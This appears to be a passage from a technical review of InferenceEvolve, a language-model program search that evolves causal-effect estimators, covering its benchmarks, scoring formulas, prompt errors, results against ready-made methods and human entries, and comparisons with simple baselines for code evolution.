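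ACIC 2022 is the only one of the four that is fully simulated. Mathematica (2022), the research company that organized the challenge, modeled the data on evaluations of programs meant to lower spending by Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. The average patient costs about $1,000 a month, but a few cost tens of thousands. Kokandakar, Kang and Deshpande (2022), in *Bayesian Causal Forests & the 2022 ACIC Data Challenge*, report 3,400 datasets, 200 from each of 17 simulated processes.

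Each dataset follows about 300,000 patients in 500 medical practices over four years, and some practices receive the treatment from the third year on. According to *On the Gaussian process limit of Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2024), the organizers state that the data satisfy parallel trends, the assumption behind difference-in-differences. In InferenceEvolve, the programs get a smaller table with one row per practice and year. They must estimate the average effect on the treated practices after treatment begins, weighted by number of patients, and give a 90% interval.

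| Benchmark | Real | Simulated | To estimate | Replicates for the search | Held-out replicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | characteristics and treatments of infants | outcomes | ITEs and ATE | 5 | 20 |
| ACIC 2016 | characteristics | treatments and outcomes | ITEs and ATE | 20 | 80 |
| LaLonde | characteristics | at least the outcomes | ITEs and ATE | 10 | 40 |
| ACIC 2022 | nothing directly | everything, modeled on Medicare records | effect on the treated, with a 90% interval | 30 | 120 |

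For each benchmark, Wang and colleagues sampled half of a larger pool of datasets and used a fifth of the sample to guide the search. To check whether the split mattered, they repeated every search using half of the sample. The held-out datasets test whether a program did well only by chance on the datasets that guided the search, but not whether it works on a different kind of data, because they come from the same simulations.

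### From the seed program to the held-out test

On IHDP, ACIC 2016 and LaLonde, the search starts from an X-learner. The seed uses cross-fitted boosted trees as outcome models. It combines the effect models for the treated, $\hat\tau_1$, and the untreated, $\hat\tau_0$, with a constant weight $g$, the share of people who received the treatment:

$$\hat\tau(x) = g\,\hat\tau_1(x) + (1 - g)\,\hat\tau_0(x).$$

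These weights are the reverse of the ones that Künzel and colleagues recommend. On IHDP, $g$ is 139/747, or about 0.19, so the seed puts 81% of the weight on $\hat\tau_0$, which relies on an outcome model fitted to only 139 infants. The standard formula would put 81% on $\hat\tau_1$. The seed is therefore probably weaker than a standard X-learner, and part of any later gain could come from correcting the weights.

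For ACIC 2022, GPT-5 wrote the seed program without feedback from the scorer. The program uses difference-in-differences and weights each practice by its number of patients. Its root mean squared error (RMSE) was 33.1, and its 90% intervals contained the true effect only 40% of the time.

The prompt for each benchmark describes the columns of the data, the score and the function the model must write, and includes a short preview of the data. On the three benchmarks with individual effects, the function returns a list of ITEs and a separate ATE, so a program can use different methods for the two. On ACIC 2022, it returns an estimate and the two ends of an interval. Wang and colleagues require the function to be deterministic and remove the columns with the true effects before running the function.

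Programs may use only four Python libraries: pandas, numpy, scikit-learn and statsmodels. These contain general tools for regression and prediction but no causal forest or meta-learner, so the model has to build them itself.

Some prompts also include advice. The IHDP prompt recommends exploring different families of estimators, such as T-, X- and DR-learners. The LaLonde prompt recommends considering whether to drop people with extreme propensity scores, and not assuming that the average effect is positive. The prompts for IHDP, ACIC 2016 and LaLonde name the benchmark, so a model could use details of the simulation that it memorized from papers.

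One iteration then goes as follows:

1. OpenEvolve draws a parent program from the archive and adds it to the prompt, along with three of the best programs, two chosen for being different, and their results.
2. It picks a language model at random. In 80% of cases this is the run's main model, either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and in the other 20% it is Claude Sonnet 4.
3. The model writes a complete new version of the function.
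4. The scorer runs the function on about a tenth of the search replicates, with a limit of three minutes, and discards it if it fails.
5. The scorer runs the surviving function on all the search replicates, with a limit of 30 minutes, and computes its score.
6. The program and its score go into a MAP-Elites archive with four islands.

The time limit covers all the datasets together. On ACIC 2016, with 20 search replicates, a program has an average of 90 seconds per dataset. A program that runs out of time scores 0, so the search favors estimators that are fast enough for practical use.

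After 100 iterations, the search stops and the scorer runs the best program once on the held-out replicates. Neither the language model nor the archive receives any held-out results, so that final program can't have adapted to them.

Wang and colleagues ran this search 96 times, once for every combination of four benchmarks, two main models, three settings of the score, two ways of splitting the data and two random seeds. Their main results come from the 48 runs (12 per benchmark) that used a fifth of the data for the search. They ran another 48 searches with proxy scores, which don't use the true effects.

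Each iteration needs one model call. For illustration, Wang and colleagues assume 12,000 input and 2,000 output tokens per call, or 1.2 million input and 0.2 million output tokens per run. At prices of, say, $1 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a run would cost $3.20. This is only an estimate, and the real cost could be higher because the settings allowed up to 8,192 output tokens per call, which would bring it to about $9.40. The code is public, and one command starts a run with a chosen benchmark, model and split.

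### The score

The scorer has to reduce several errors to one number. For the three benchmarks with individual effects, the number is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \log\bigl(1 + \sqrt{\text{PEHE}}\bigr) + \lambda \log\bigl(1 + \text{ATE error}\bigr)},$$

where both errors are averages over the search replicates and the logarithms are natural. A perfect estimator scores 1, and larger errors push the score toward 0.

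Take $\lambda = 1$ and the held-out results on IHDP. The best ready-made method there was BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which predicts outcomes by adding up many small decision trees. It had a √PEHE of 2.41 and an ATE error of 0.11:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \log 3.41 + \log 1.11} = \frac{1}{1 + 1.227 + 0.104} \approx 0.43.$$

The best evolved program had errors of 1.22 and 0.06:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \log 2.22 + \log 1.06} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.798 + 0.058} \approx 0.54.$$

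Both errors fell by about half, but the score rose by only a quarter. The score is useful for ranking programs, but the errors are a better measure of how much a program has improved.

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the average effect counts compared with the individual effects. Wang and colleagues tried 0.2, 1 and 5. Suppose program A has a √PEHE of 1.20 and an ATE error of 0.12, while program B has 1.30 and 0.06. Their scores are:

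| $\lambda$ | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.552 | 0.542 |
| 1 | 0.526 | 0.529 |
| 5 | 0.425 | 0.471 |

A scores higher when $\lambda$ is small because it estimates individual effects better, and B scores higher when $\lambda$ is large because it estimates the average effect better. With errors of this size, cutting the ATE error by 0.01 raises the score about as much as cutting √PEHE by 0.02 when $\lambda$ is 1, or by 0.1 when $\lambda$ is 5. The same program's score also falls as $\lambda$ rises, so scores from runs with different values of $\lambda$ are not comparable. Wang and colleagues compare such runs by their errors instead.

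The units of the outcome also affect the score, because the formula adds 1 to each error before taking the logarithm. For an outcome in dollars, a √PEHE of 5,000 would cap the score at 0.105, and halving the error would raise the cap only to 0.113. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting normalized errors for LaLonde.

ACIC 2022 asks for one average effect and an interval, so its score uses the RMSE of the estimated effect across replicates and the coverage of the intervals:

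$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \log(1 + \text{RMSE}) + \lambda \log\left(1 + \dfrac{|\text{coverage} - 0.9|}{0.9}\right)}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the seed's RMSE of 33.1 and coverage of 0.40 give a score of 0.201. Raising the coverage to 0.90 without changing the estimates would lift the score to 0.221, while halving the RMSE without changing the coverage would lift it to 0.232.

The formula doesn't include interval width, and its penalty for coverage above 90% is small because coverage can't exceed 100%. If the seed reported intervals so wide that they always contained the true effect, its score would rise to 0.216, even though the intervals would be useless. Coverage of exactly 90% still scores best, so the formula favors programs whose interval widths are tuned to reach that target on the search replicates.

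### Errors in the prompts

In the prompts for IHDP and ACIC 2016, Wang and colleagues print the formula correctly but instruct the model to "Minimise score". Higher scores are better, so a model that followed this literally would try to write the worst estimator it could. The error probably did little damage, because the archive favors high-scoring estimators regardless of the prompt, and the prompts also direct the model toward stable, well-known kinds of estimators.

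The ACIC 2022 prompt wrongly describes the data as coming from a "multisite randomized trial" in which chance decided which practices got the treatment. According to Mathematica's description of the challenge, participation is not random. The organizers deliberately made it hard to tell whether the treatment helped practices or whether those that chose to join were already on a better path. Kokandakar and colleagues report that only one of the 17 processes has no confounding. *A General Bayesian Nonparametric Approach for Estimating Population-Level and Conditional Causal Effects* (2025) likewise counts 16 confounded scenarios and one similar to a randomized trial.

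The difference matters for accuracy. Kokandakar and colleagues entered the challenge with a Bayesian method related to BART. Its RMSE was about 9 in the process without confounding, but its median RMSE across all 17 processes was about 22. InferenceEvolve's pool contains 300 datasets and each process has only 200, so at least 100 of the datasets in the pool must be confounded.

A model that relied on the prompt could reasonably skip adjusting for differences between practices. The seed's difference-in-differences method already removes fixed differences between them, and the scorer, which has the true effects, gives low scores to programs that fail to remove enough confounding. With real data, the true effects would be unknown, so the scorer could not detect the mistake.

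## What the evolved causal estimators contain and how they scored

Although the prompts contained mistakes, InferenceEvolve's best program on each benchmark had lower errors on the held-out replicates than any ready-made method that Wang and colleagues tested. Typical programs did less well. The table covers the 12 main runs on each benchmark.

| Benchmark and measure | Best ready-made method | Best run | Mean run ± standard error | Share beating the ready-made method |
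|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP, √PEHE | 2.41 (BART) | 1.22 | 1.39 ± 0.02 | 100% |
| IHDP, ATE error | 0.110 (BART) | 0.063 | 0.081 ± 0.005 | 100% |
| ACIC 2016, √PEHE | 1.28 (causal forest) | 0.86 | 1.01 ± 0.04 | 100% |
| ACIC 2016, ATE error | 0.147 (causal forest) | 0.087 | 0.114 ± 0.011 | 100% |
| LaLonde, √PEHE | 0.765 (BART) | 0.598 | 0.704 ± 0.016 | 83% |
| LaLonde, ATE error | 0.048 (raw difference) | 0.033 | 0.057 ± 0.004 | 17% |
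| ACIC 2022, RMSE | 23.40 (adjustment for recorded confounders) | 14.41 | 22.58 ± 2.39 | 50% |

The best of 12 runs is partly luck, so someone who runs the search once should expect something like the mean result. On IHDP, √PEHE fell by 49% in the best run and 42% on average. The figures are 33% and 21% on ACIC 2016, and 22% and 8% on LaLonde. On ACIC 2022, the RMSE fell by 38% in the best run but only 3.5% on average, which is about a third of the standard error and could easily be chance.

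RMSE on ACIC 2022 varied widely between runs. The mean was 22.58 but the median was 18.8, so the better six runs all had an RMSE of 18.8 or lower. The other six must then have averaged at least 26.4, which is worse than the ready-made method.

The 50% in that row seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' report that eight of the 12 runs beat an RMSE of 23.2, and therefore also 23.40. Both figures could be right if the 50% counts settings instead of runs, with each of the six combinations of main model and $\lambda$ averaged over its two random seeds. Every share in the table is a multiple of one sixth, which fits that reading.

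LaLonde is the benchmark where evolution helped least with the average effect. The average run estimated it less accurately than the raw difference between treated and untreated people did. That would be surprising on the original data, where the raw difference is far from the true effect. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) replaced the control group of the real job-training study with people from the same income survey that InferenceEvolve's prompt names. The raw difference was −$15,205, while the experiment had found an effect of +$1,794. This strengthens the suspicion that the simulated data are less confounded than the prompt suggests.

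The search settings affected the scores less than the choice of benchmark did. Small values of $\lambda$, which put less weight on the average effect, generally gave lower held-out errors on the three benchmarks with individual effects, but $\lambda$ made little difference on ACIC 2022. Searching on half of the datasets instead of a fifth gave similar results.

### The comparison with 58 human entries

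Wang and colleagues compared their programs with people's work on only one of the four benchmarks, ACIC 2022, using 58 submissions to the original challenge. The median submission had an RMSE of 23.2 dollars per patient per month, and its 90% intervals contained the true effect 57% of the time. The 12 evolved programs had a median RMSE of 18.8 and a median coverage of 84%. The best program was more accurate than 51 of the 58 submissions.

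Wang and colleagues also report that their top two programs lie on the Pareto frontier. An entry is on the frontier if no other entry beats it on both measures at once, here a low RMSE and coverage close to 90%. Take three invented entries:

| Entry | RMSE | Coverage | Distance from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 70% | 20 points |
| B | 15 | 88% | 2 points |
| C | 18 | 80% | 10 points |

B beats C on both measures, so C is off the frontier. A is more accurate than B but has worse intervals, so neither beats the other on both measures and both are on the frontier. Similarly, no human submission had both a lower RMSE and better coverage than either of the two evolved programs. Some submissions did have a lower RMSE, but their coverage must have been no closer to 90%.

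A program can be on the frontier without estimating accurately. If someone widened the seed program's intervals until they contained the truth exactly 90% of the time, no program could have better coverage, so the seed program would be on the frontier despite its RMSE of 33.1 and very wide intervals. The 51 out of 58 result is stronger evidence because it concerns accuracy alone.

The human entrants also worked under harder conditions. Kokandakar and colleagues, who entered the challenge, received the true effects only after it ended. InferenceEvolve's scorer computed every candidate's error from the true effects in 30 datasets from the same pool as the held-out ones. The entrants would probably have done better too if they could have submitted 100 versions and seen the true error of each. The comparison therefore shows that the search can produce a competitive estimator when the true effects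 are available for scoring.

Part of the gap in coverage may come from the form of the data. Kokandakar and colleagues ran their method on individual patient records and on a table with one row per practice and year, the form that InferenceEvolve's programs receive. Their 90% intervals contained the truth 52% of the time on average with patient records and 84% with the practice table, the same as the median evolved program, while the RMSE rose only from 20.5 to 23.0. The table alone doesn't guarantee good intervals, since the seed program used it and reached 40% coverage.

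The mix of datasets also affects RMSE. On the practice table, the same method by Kokandakar and colleagues had an RMSE of 11.1 in the easiest of the 17 simulated processes and 34.1 in the hardest. If the 300 datasets in InferenceEvolve's pool overrepresent the easier processes, its programs would look better than entries judged on all 3,400.

Chou and colleagues, most of whom work at Netflix, made a similar comparison on ACIC 2016, which Wang and colleagues did not. Their software gives a language model a fixed set of analysis steps with a standard doubly robust estimator, so nothing evolves. On 231 datasets, three from each of the 77 settings, its error in estimating the effect on the treated was competitive with that of 44 methods from the original competition, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. We can't infer from this how InferenceEvolve would rank,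 because its programs estimate individual effects and the ATE instead.

Chou and colleagues point out that the ACIC 2016 data largely identify the effect on the treated but not the ATE. If that holds for the five processes in InferenceEvolve, some untreated people have no comparable treated people, so a program can only estimate their effects by extrapolating. A search with access to the true effects can find which kind of extrapolation suits the simulation, but an analyst with real data can't do this because the true effects are unknown.

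### One ACIC 2022 program, step by step

For each benchmark, Wang and colleagues print the history of a strong run. On ACIC 2022, the seed was a regression with a separate intercept for every practice and every year, a common way to do difference-in-differences. These are the iterations at which the run found a new best program:

| Iteration | Main change | RMSE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | seed program | 33.1 | 0.40 |
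| 2 | practices' characteristics, with a penalty on large coefficients | 31.7 | 0.55 |
| 14 | each practice's mean spending before the treatment | 28.7 | 0.55 |
| 16 | adjusted intervals | 27.1 | 0.75 |
| 22 | subtracts that mean from spending and keeps only the years after treatment | 18.5 | 0.95 |
| 52 | each practice's earlier trend | 15.3 | 0.90 |
| 88 | smaller refinements | 15.2 | 0.90 |

Nearly half of the total gain came between iterations 16 and 22, when the program began to analyze how much each practice's spending had changed instead of how high it was.

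At first sight, this should have changed little, because the seed's practice intercepts already remove fixed differences between practices. If every practice appears in every year with the same weight, a regression with these intercepts and no other variables gives the same answer as subtracting each practice's earlier mean.

Subtraction most likely helped because it makes the change in spending the outcome, and characteristics that stay constant over time, such as a practice's location, can predict which practices' spending would have grown faster anyway. In a regression with practice intercepts, these characteristics can't explain anything because the intercepts have already absorbed them.

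Suppose spending per patient rose from $1,000 to $1,060 at treated practices and from $900 to $930 at untreated practices. Plain difference-in-differences gives an effect of $60 − $30 = $30. Now suppose that, without treatment, spending grows by $50 at practices with many older patients and by $10 at the others. Half of the untreated practices and three-quarters of the treated practices have many older patients. This explains the untreated practices' average growth of $30, but the treated practices would have grown by 0.75 × $50 + 0.25 × $10 = $40 without treatment. The effect is therefore $60 − $40 = $20, and plain difference-in-differences overstates it by half.

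This matches how the challenge data work. Kokandakar and colleagues built their entry on the assumption that, among patients and practices with the same characteristics, treatment is unrelated to how spending would have changed without it.

The final program computes each practice's patient-weighted mean and slope of spending before the treatment and subtracts the mean from later spending. It then picks the eight characteristics that correlate most strongly with the change in spending among untreated practices, fits a regression on those practices for each year, and uses it to predict how much spending at the treated practices would have changed without treatment. The estimated effect is the patient-weighted average difference between the actual and predicted changes. For the interval, the program computes the variance in two ways, uses the larger one and increases the standard error by 5%.

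The program's name begins with "DR", for doubly robust, but Wang and colleagues describe no propensity model in it. Without one, it is an outcome regression applied to changes and depends on that regression being correct. The 5% adjustment also has no basis in theory, and is the sort that a search will find when the score rewards coverage near 90%.

It is unclear which datasets the figures in this history come from. Wang and colleagues state that every quantitative claim in their main text, which includes the fall from 33.1 to 15.2, uses held-out replicates. The coverage figures confirm that they don't come from the search replicates, because coverage can't be 0.55 with 30 datasets or 0.90 with the 75 in the larger split. They could come from the 120 held-out datasets, but every coverage figure is a multiple of 0.05, which would be a remarkable coincidence with 120 datasets and is guaranteed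 with 20. The seed's figures match an earlier test on 50 datasets. The history is therefore a reasonable guide to which changes helped, but the 14.41 in the results table, which comes from another run, is the safer figure for how good the programs became.

### What became of the X-learner seed

The other three searches started from the X-learner with reversed weights. The printed seed code computes `g * tau1 + (1 - g) * tau0`, where `tau1` is the effect model fitted to treated people, whereas Künzel and colleagues multiply `tau0` by `g`.

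The best ACIC 2016 program in the printed history combines its two terms in the correct order, as `ps * tau0 + (1 - ps) * tau1`, where `ps` is each person's propensity score from a random forest. An edit early in that run introduced this formula and lowered √PEHE from 1.225 to 1.028, and the final program has exactly the same error values. Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to the new propensity model, which replaced a constant. But the same edit also swapped the two terms, which were in the wrong order in the seed program, so part of the gain may come from fixing that mistake.

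If half of the people are treated, the two formulas give equal weights and the swap does nothing. The further the treated share is from half, the more the swap matters. One could measure its contribution by exchanging only the two terms in the seed and running it again.

The best IHDP program never made the repair. Its history shows √PEHE falling from 1.613 to 1.253 through three changes:

- The outcome models became a mix of 70% boosted trees and 30% ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps coefficients small.
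- Small neural networks replaced boosted trees as the models of the effect.
- The constant weight $g$ became a different weight for each infant.

The linear part of the mix suits this benchmark because the simulated outcome of treated infants is linear in their characteristics. The label "TARNet-style" is misleading because the program's networks are separate and predict effects rather than outcomes.

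The new weight is odd. The program standardizes the infants' characteristics, takes the average absolute value of each infant's characteristics, and rescales the results so that the most ordinary infant gets $f_i = 0$ and the most unusual gets $f_i = 1$. The weight is then

$$g_i = g + 0.1\,(f_i - 0.5),$$

with limits at 0.05 and 0.95 that never apply here. Since $g$ is about 0.19, the weights run from about 0.14 to 0.24.

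The formula doesn't estimate any infant's chance of treatment, although Wang and colleagues call it propensity weighting. An infant who was almost certain to be treated can be just as unusual as one who was almost certain not to be. The weight also depends on who else is in the dataset, because one extremely unusual infant would lower $f_i$ for all the others. Wang and colleagues give no statistical reason for the formula. Its effect is small, since the new weight moves the estimate by at most 0.05 if the two effect models disagree by 1 for some infant.

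The program multiplies `tau1` by this weight, as the seed did, so 76% to 86% of each infant's estimate still comes from the model that would get little weight under the standard formula. This may help on IHDP. The treated outcome follows a straight line, which 139 infants may be enough to learn, and the more heavily weighted model can then learn the harder, exponential curve from the real outcomes of 608 untreated infants. If so, the reversed weights work because of how this simulation generates outcomes, and the program could do badly on data where the treated outcome is the complicated one.

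On LaLonde, the printed program went furthest from the seed. It uses the standard X-learner weights and adds an R-learner, which was not in the seed. The R-learner's code divides each person's outcome residual by the treatment residual and fits a regression to the ratios, weighted by the squared treatment residual. This is the same as minimizing Nie and Wager's formula, since

$$(T - \hat e)^2\left(\frac{Y - \hat m}{T - \hat e} - \tau\right)^2 = \bigl(Y - \hat m - (T - \hat e)\,\tau\bigr)^2.$$

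The program estimates each person's effect as a weighted average, 60% X-learner and 40% R-learner. Then it adds a constant to all the estimates so that their mean equals a doubly robust estimate of the average effect. If the weighted estimates average 1.7 and the doubly robust estimate is 2.0, everyone's estimate rises by 0.3. This makes sense because doubly robust estimators are good at estimating averages, and the shift doesn't change the differences between people. Finally, the program clips the most extreme 1% of estimates at each end.

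The printed LaLonde errors, 1.359 for √PEHE and 0.161 for the ATE, are much higher than BART's 0.765 and 0.07 in the held-out comparison. The printed errors are probably on a different scale, so we can't use them to compare this program with the ready-made methods.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the median run reached 90% of its final score by iteration 5 on IHDP, 12 on ACIC 2016 and 16 on ACIC 2022, but only around iteration 75 on LaLonde. Reaching 90% early is weak evidence of fast progress, because the score changes slowly with the error. In the printed IHDP run, the seed's errors correspond to a score of 0.504 and the final program's to 0.545, so the seed already had 92% of the final score.

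### How much is new

Wang and colleagues classified the final programs from all 96 runs scored on true effects, 24 per benchmark, including runs that used half of the data for the search. They asked three language models to name each program's family and the most similar published method, and took the majority vote. Two graduate students who knew causal inference reviewed the results.

| Benchmark | Seed | Most common families among the 24 final programs |
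|---|---|---|
| ACIC 2022 | difference-in-differences regression | linear regression for repeated measurements (21) |
| ACIC 2016 | X-learner | X-learner (18) |
| IHDP | X-learner | X-learner (15), T-learner (6) |
| LaLonde | X-learner | DR-learner (13), mixtures of several methods (5) |

The seeds explain much of this pattern, which Wang and colleagues see as evidence that the search adapts its strategy to each dataset. On the first three benchmarks, 54 of the 72 programs ended in the family they started from. LaLonde is the exception. Its seed was the same X-learner, but most runs left it for doubly robust methods, though its prompt also advised the models to consider propensity scores and overlap.

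The similarity of the code suggests the same. Wang and colleagues compared programs by the words and symbols they share, giving rare ones more weight, on a scale where 1 means the same vocabulary in the same proportions. Pairs of programs averaged 0.359 within a benchmark and 0.228 across benchmarks, which they take to confirm genuine adaptation. But pairs of one ACIC 2016 program and one IHDP program averaged 0.352, almost the same as the 0.353 for pairs of ACIC 2016 programs. Much of the reason for the low average across benchmarks is ACIC 2022, which has a different data format, seed and quantity to estimate.

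The programs also became more like published code. Similarity to the closest of seven reference programs from public statistics packages rose from a median of 0.446 for programs that models wrote without any search to 0.640 by iteration 20, and then stayed there. Most of the remaining 80 iterations went into refinements. The language-model judges counted the parts that the standard version of each method lacks:

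| Component | Programs, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Cross-fitting | 41 |
| More robust uncertainty estimates or adjusted coverage | 32 |
| Weighting by patients or practices | 19 |
| Combining several estimators | 17 |
| A constant or makeshift propensity score | 15 |
| Clipping of extreme propensity scores | 14 |

Wang and colleagues call these components novel, but only in the sense that the judges found them missing from the textbook form of the method. Cross-fitting is standard practice and was already in the X-learner seed, as was the constant propensity score, which is a weakness. Wei, Epland and Liu (2023) entered a deliberately simple version of weighted difference-in-differences, with strong assumptions, in the 2022 challenge and finished in the top half, as they report in *Inverse Probability Weighting Difference-in-Differences (IPWDID)*. The comparison of changes that helped the ACIC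 2022 program so much is the core of difference-in-differences, and Roth, Sant’Anna and colleagues (2023) call the basic assumptions of that method well understood in their review of it.

These programs are new only in how they combine known methods, such as a 60/40 blend of two learners shifted to match a doubly robust average. A skilled analyst could have built any of them, and Wang and colleagues describe the search as rediscovering and adapting scientific procedures. The judges agreed on a program's family in 84 of 96 cases but on its closest published method in only 42, which is consistent with programs assembled from several known methods. In the printed code, the IHDP weight based on how unusual an infant is comes closest to an invention, but it is also the least justified part.

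The programs grew longer as they improved, from a median of 54 lines in the baseline programs to 104 in the evolved ones. When language models summarized each program as a paragraph for a scientific paper, the median summary also grew, from about 173 words to 263. The score does not penalize length, so an edit that adds 20 lines and lowers the error slightly still counts as an improvement.

Longer code is harder to check, and the reversed weights show how easily a mistake in it can go unnoticed. In Chou and colleagues' software, the language model instead calls established statistics packages and fills in a standard notebook, partly so that the analysis stays short enough for a person to review.

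## How much of the gain comes from evolution

Since the evolved estimators consist mostly of known parts, a language model might have written similar programs without evolution. A gain over a ready-made method can come from four sources. The model may have learned a better method in training. The search may find a better program just by making many attempts and keeping the best. The loop may improve programs by building on earlier ones that scored well. People may also contribute through their choice of the form of the problem, the seed program and the advice in the prompt.

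Generating many independent programs can look like evolution because both produce a long list of programs from which the best is chosen. If 3% of rewrites contain a useful change, at least one of 100 independent rewrites will contain it with 95% probability, so an evolutionary loop adds little. If the best program needs two such changes, each occurring independently, only 0.09% of rewrites contain both, and finding one takes about 1,100 attempts on average. A loop that keeps whichever change appears first and then looks for the other needs about 50. This works only if the first change raises the score on its own, because otherwise the loop is likely to discard it.

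### Removing parts of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Researchers often test what a component contributes by removing it and running the rest as before, which they call an ablation. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did this with FunSearch on the complete symmetric admissible set for strings of length 15, with five runs of each version:

| Version | Runs that completed the set |
|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
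| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (every program comes from the initial prompt) | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton (the program lists the strings in order itself) | 0 of 5 |
| The open model StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

The counts of successful runs are weak evidence on their own. If two of ten runs succeed, and five of the ten use the full version, both successes will come from the full version 22% of the time by chance. Set sizes are more informative. The full version's sets were larger on average than those of the four versions in the middle of the table that keep Codey, and removing evolution or the skeleton reduced set sizes the most. The single-island runs still found large sets, and the StarCoder runs found sets large enough to beat the earlier bound on the growth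 rate of cap sets.

The team wrote the list of operations allowed in the random edits by hand, such as taking a sum or a remainder. They tuned it so that the edits could in principle reproduce FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding that operations were missing. After more than 50 million programs, every run was at least 240 strings short of the 3,003 in the complete set. The seed program starts 1,161 short, so the loop and the skeleton closed up to 79% of the gap without a language model. The researchers had not expected random edits to do that well.

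Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. They report that evolution, extra context in the prompts, evolving whole files and using strong models all contributed significantly.

Ablations like these show that a part matters within a system designed around it, but not that the system beats a simpler method set up with equal care and money.

### Two simple baselines at equal cost

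Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared code evolution with two baselines in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. The first, independent sampling, gives a model the same prompt repeatedly, runs every program it writes and keeps the best.

The second, sequential sampling, generates 20 programs in each of ten generations, then starts again from nothing. From the second generation on, each prompt includes three programs from the previous generation with their results. The method picks these three at random from those that ran without errors. It therefore builds on earlier programs without selecting for high scores, although the model can see which of the three did best.

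The team compared both with ShinkaEvolve on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models, which paid for 500 to 800 programs from ShinkaEvolve. All methods got the same prompts, with minimal advice. The AlphaEvolve column is only for reference, since that system probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

| Problem | Better is | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
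|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak density of a sum | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Max–min distance ratio, 16 points | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
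| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one, 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Sum of radii, 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Many of the differences are tiny, and ShinkaEvolve clearly won on the second autocorrelation inequality. Each problem also had only one run, because running all three methods once costs more than $70. The table is therefore stronger evidence that ShinkaEvolve has no large advantage at this budget than that the baselines are better. The comparison was not designed to disadvantage ShinkaEvolve. Risi works at Sakana AI, which built it, its lead author helped with the runs, and the team tuned some of its settings because the defaults were not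 competitive.

Gideoni and colleagues also tried OpenEvolve, which InferenceEvolve is built on. It crashed with Gemini models, so they ran it for 300 iterations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. It worked on six of the nine problems and ranked last of the four methods on average. Because the other methods used different models, these results are weak evidence about the quality of OpenEvolve's loop.

The results were similar for heuristics, meaning programs that find good but not provably optimal solutions to hard optimization problems. Each method wrote 50 programs for each of ten tasks, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. To explain this, Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may waste attempts by sometimes editing files instead of rewriting them, and that building every program on earlier ones may commit it to a poor approach.

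Independent sampling did worse in ten machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, where each method had 24 hours per competition. The comparison system was AIDE, a program search designed for such contests. Independent sampling matched or beat it in only two of the ten, while sequential sampling did so in six. First drafts almost never ran because of details that the task descriptions left out, so the team had to let both baselines debug their programs using the error messages. (In a further test on designing chains of model calls, noisy scores hid any difference between the methods.)

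### The form of the problem and the prompt

The same study measured how much the people who set up a search contribute. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles includes the best known result, a suggestion to place circles at the corners and edges, and the name of a suitable optimization library. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a prompt that only described the task. Six runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but comparing a system that has such hints with one that doesn't is clearly unfair.

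Hints that help one method can hurt another. On circle packing, the baselines scored slightly lower with ShinkaEvolve's prompt than with the plain one (2.626 against 2.632 for independent sampling, and 2.621 against 2.636 for sequential sampling). Gideoni and colleagues suspect that people wrote the hints to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tended to make. In an earlier test, though, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's result after 1,000 samples when the prompt included a function that computes the largest possible radii for given centers.

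Changing the formulation of the problem had a larger effect than the search. In the uncertainty inequality problem, a function and its Fourier transform must both be zero or negative at the origin, and the goal is to make both become nonnegative, and stay so, as close to the origin as possible. The standard approach builds the function from a family of polynomials and searches for the best coefficients. With the four terms allowed in AlphaEvolve's version, every method in the table lowered the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to make the arithmetic more stable. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 with this formulation for the same $20, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

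They also tested the reverse by making the circle problem harder, capping each radius at 0.1. All three methods then ended at 2.514, compared with about 2.64 without the cap. In these cases the formulation limited the best possible result, and each method was good enough to reach it.

Information from outside the model can also improve results. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) introduced DeepEvolve, which adds literature research to program search. On a task of predicting molecular properties, the search without literature research raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797 in its first generation and then stopped improving, while the search with it reached 0.815. On a circle-packing task, the best score was 2.735 without literature research and 2.981 with it.

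### What changes during a run

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected full records of 121 runs in a dataset called EvoTrace, because final scores don't show how a run reached them. The runs used five language models and four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six mathematical problems and ten programming contests. Each run had 100 iterations.

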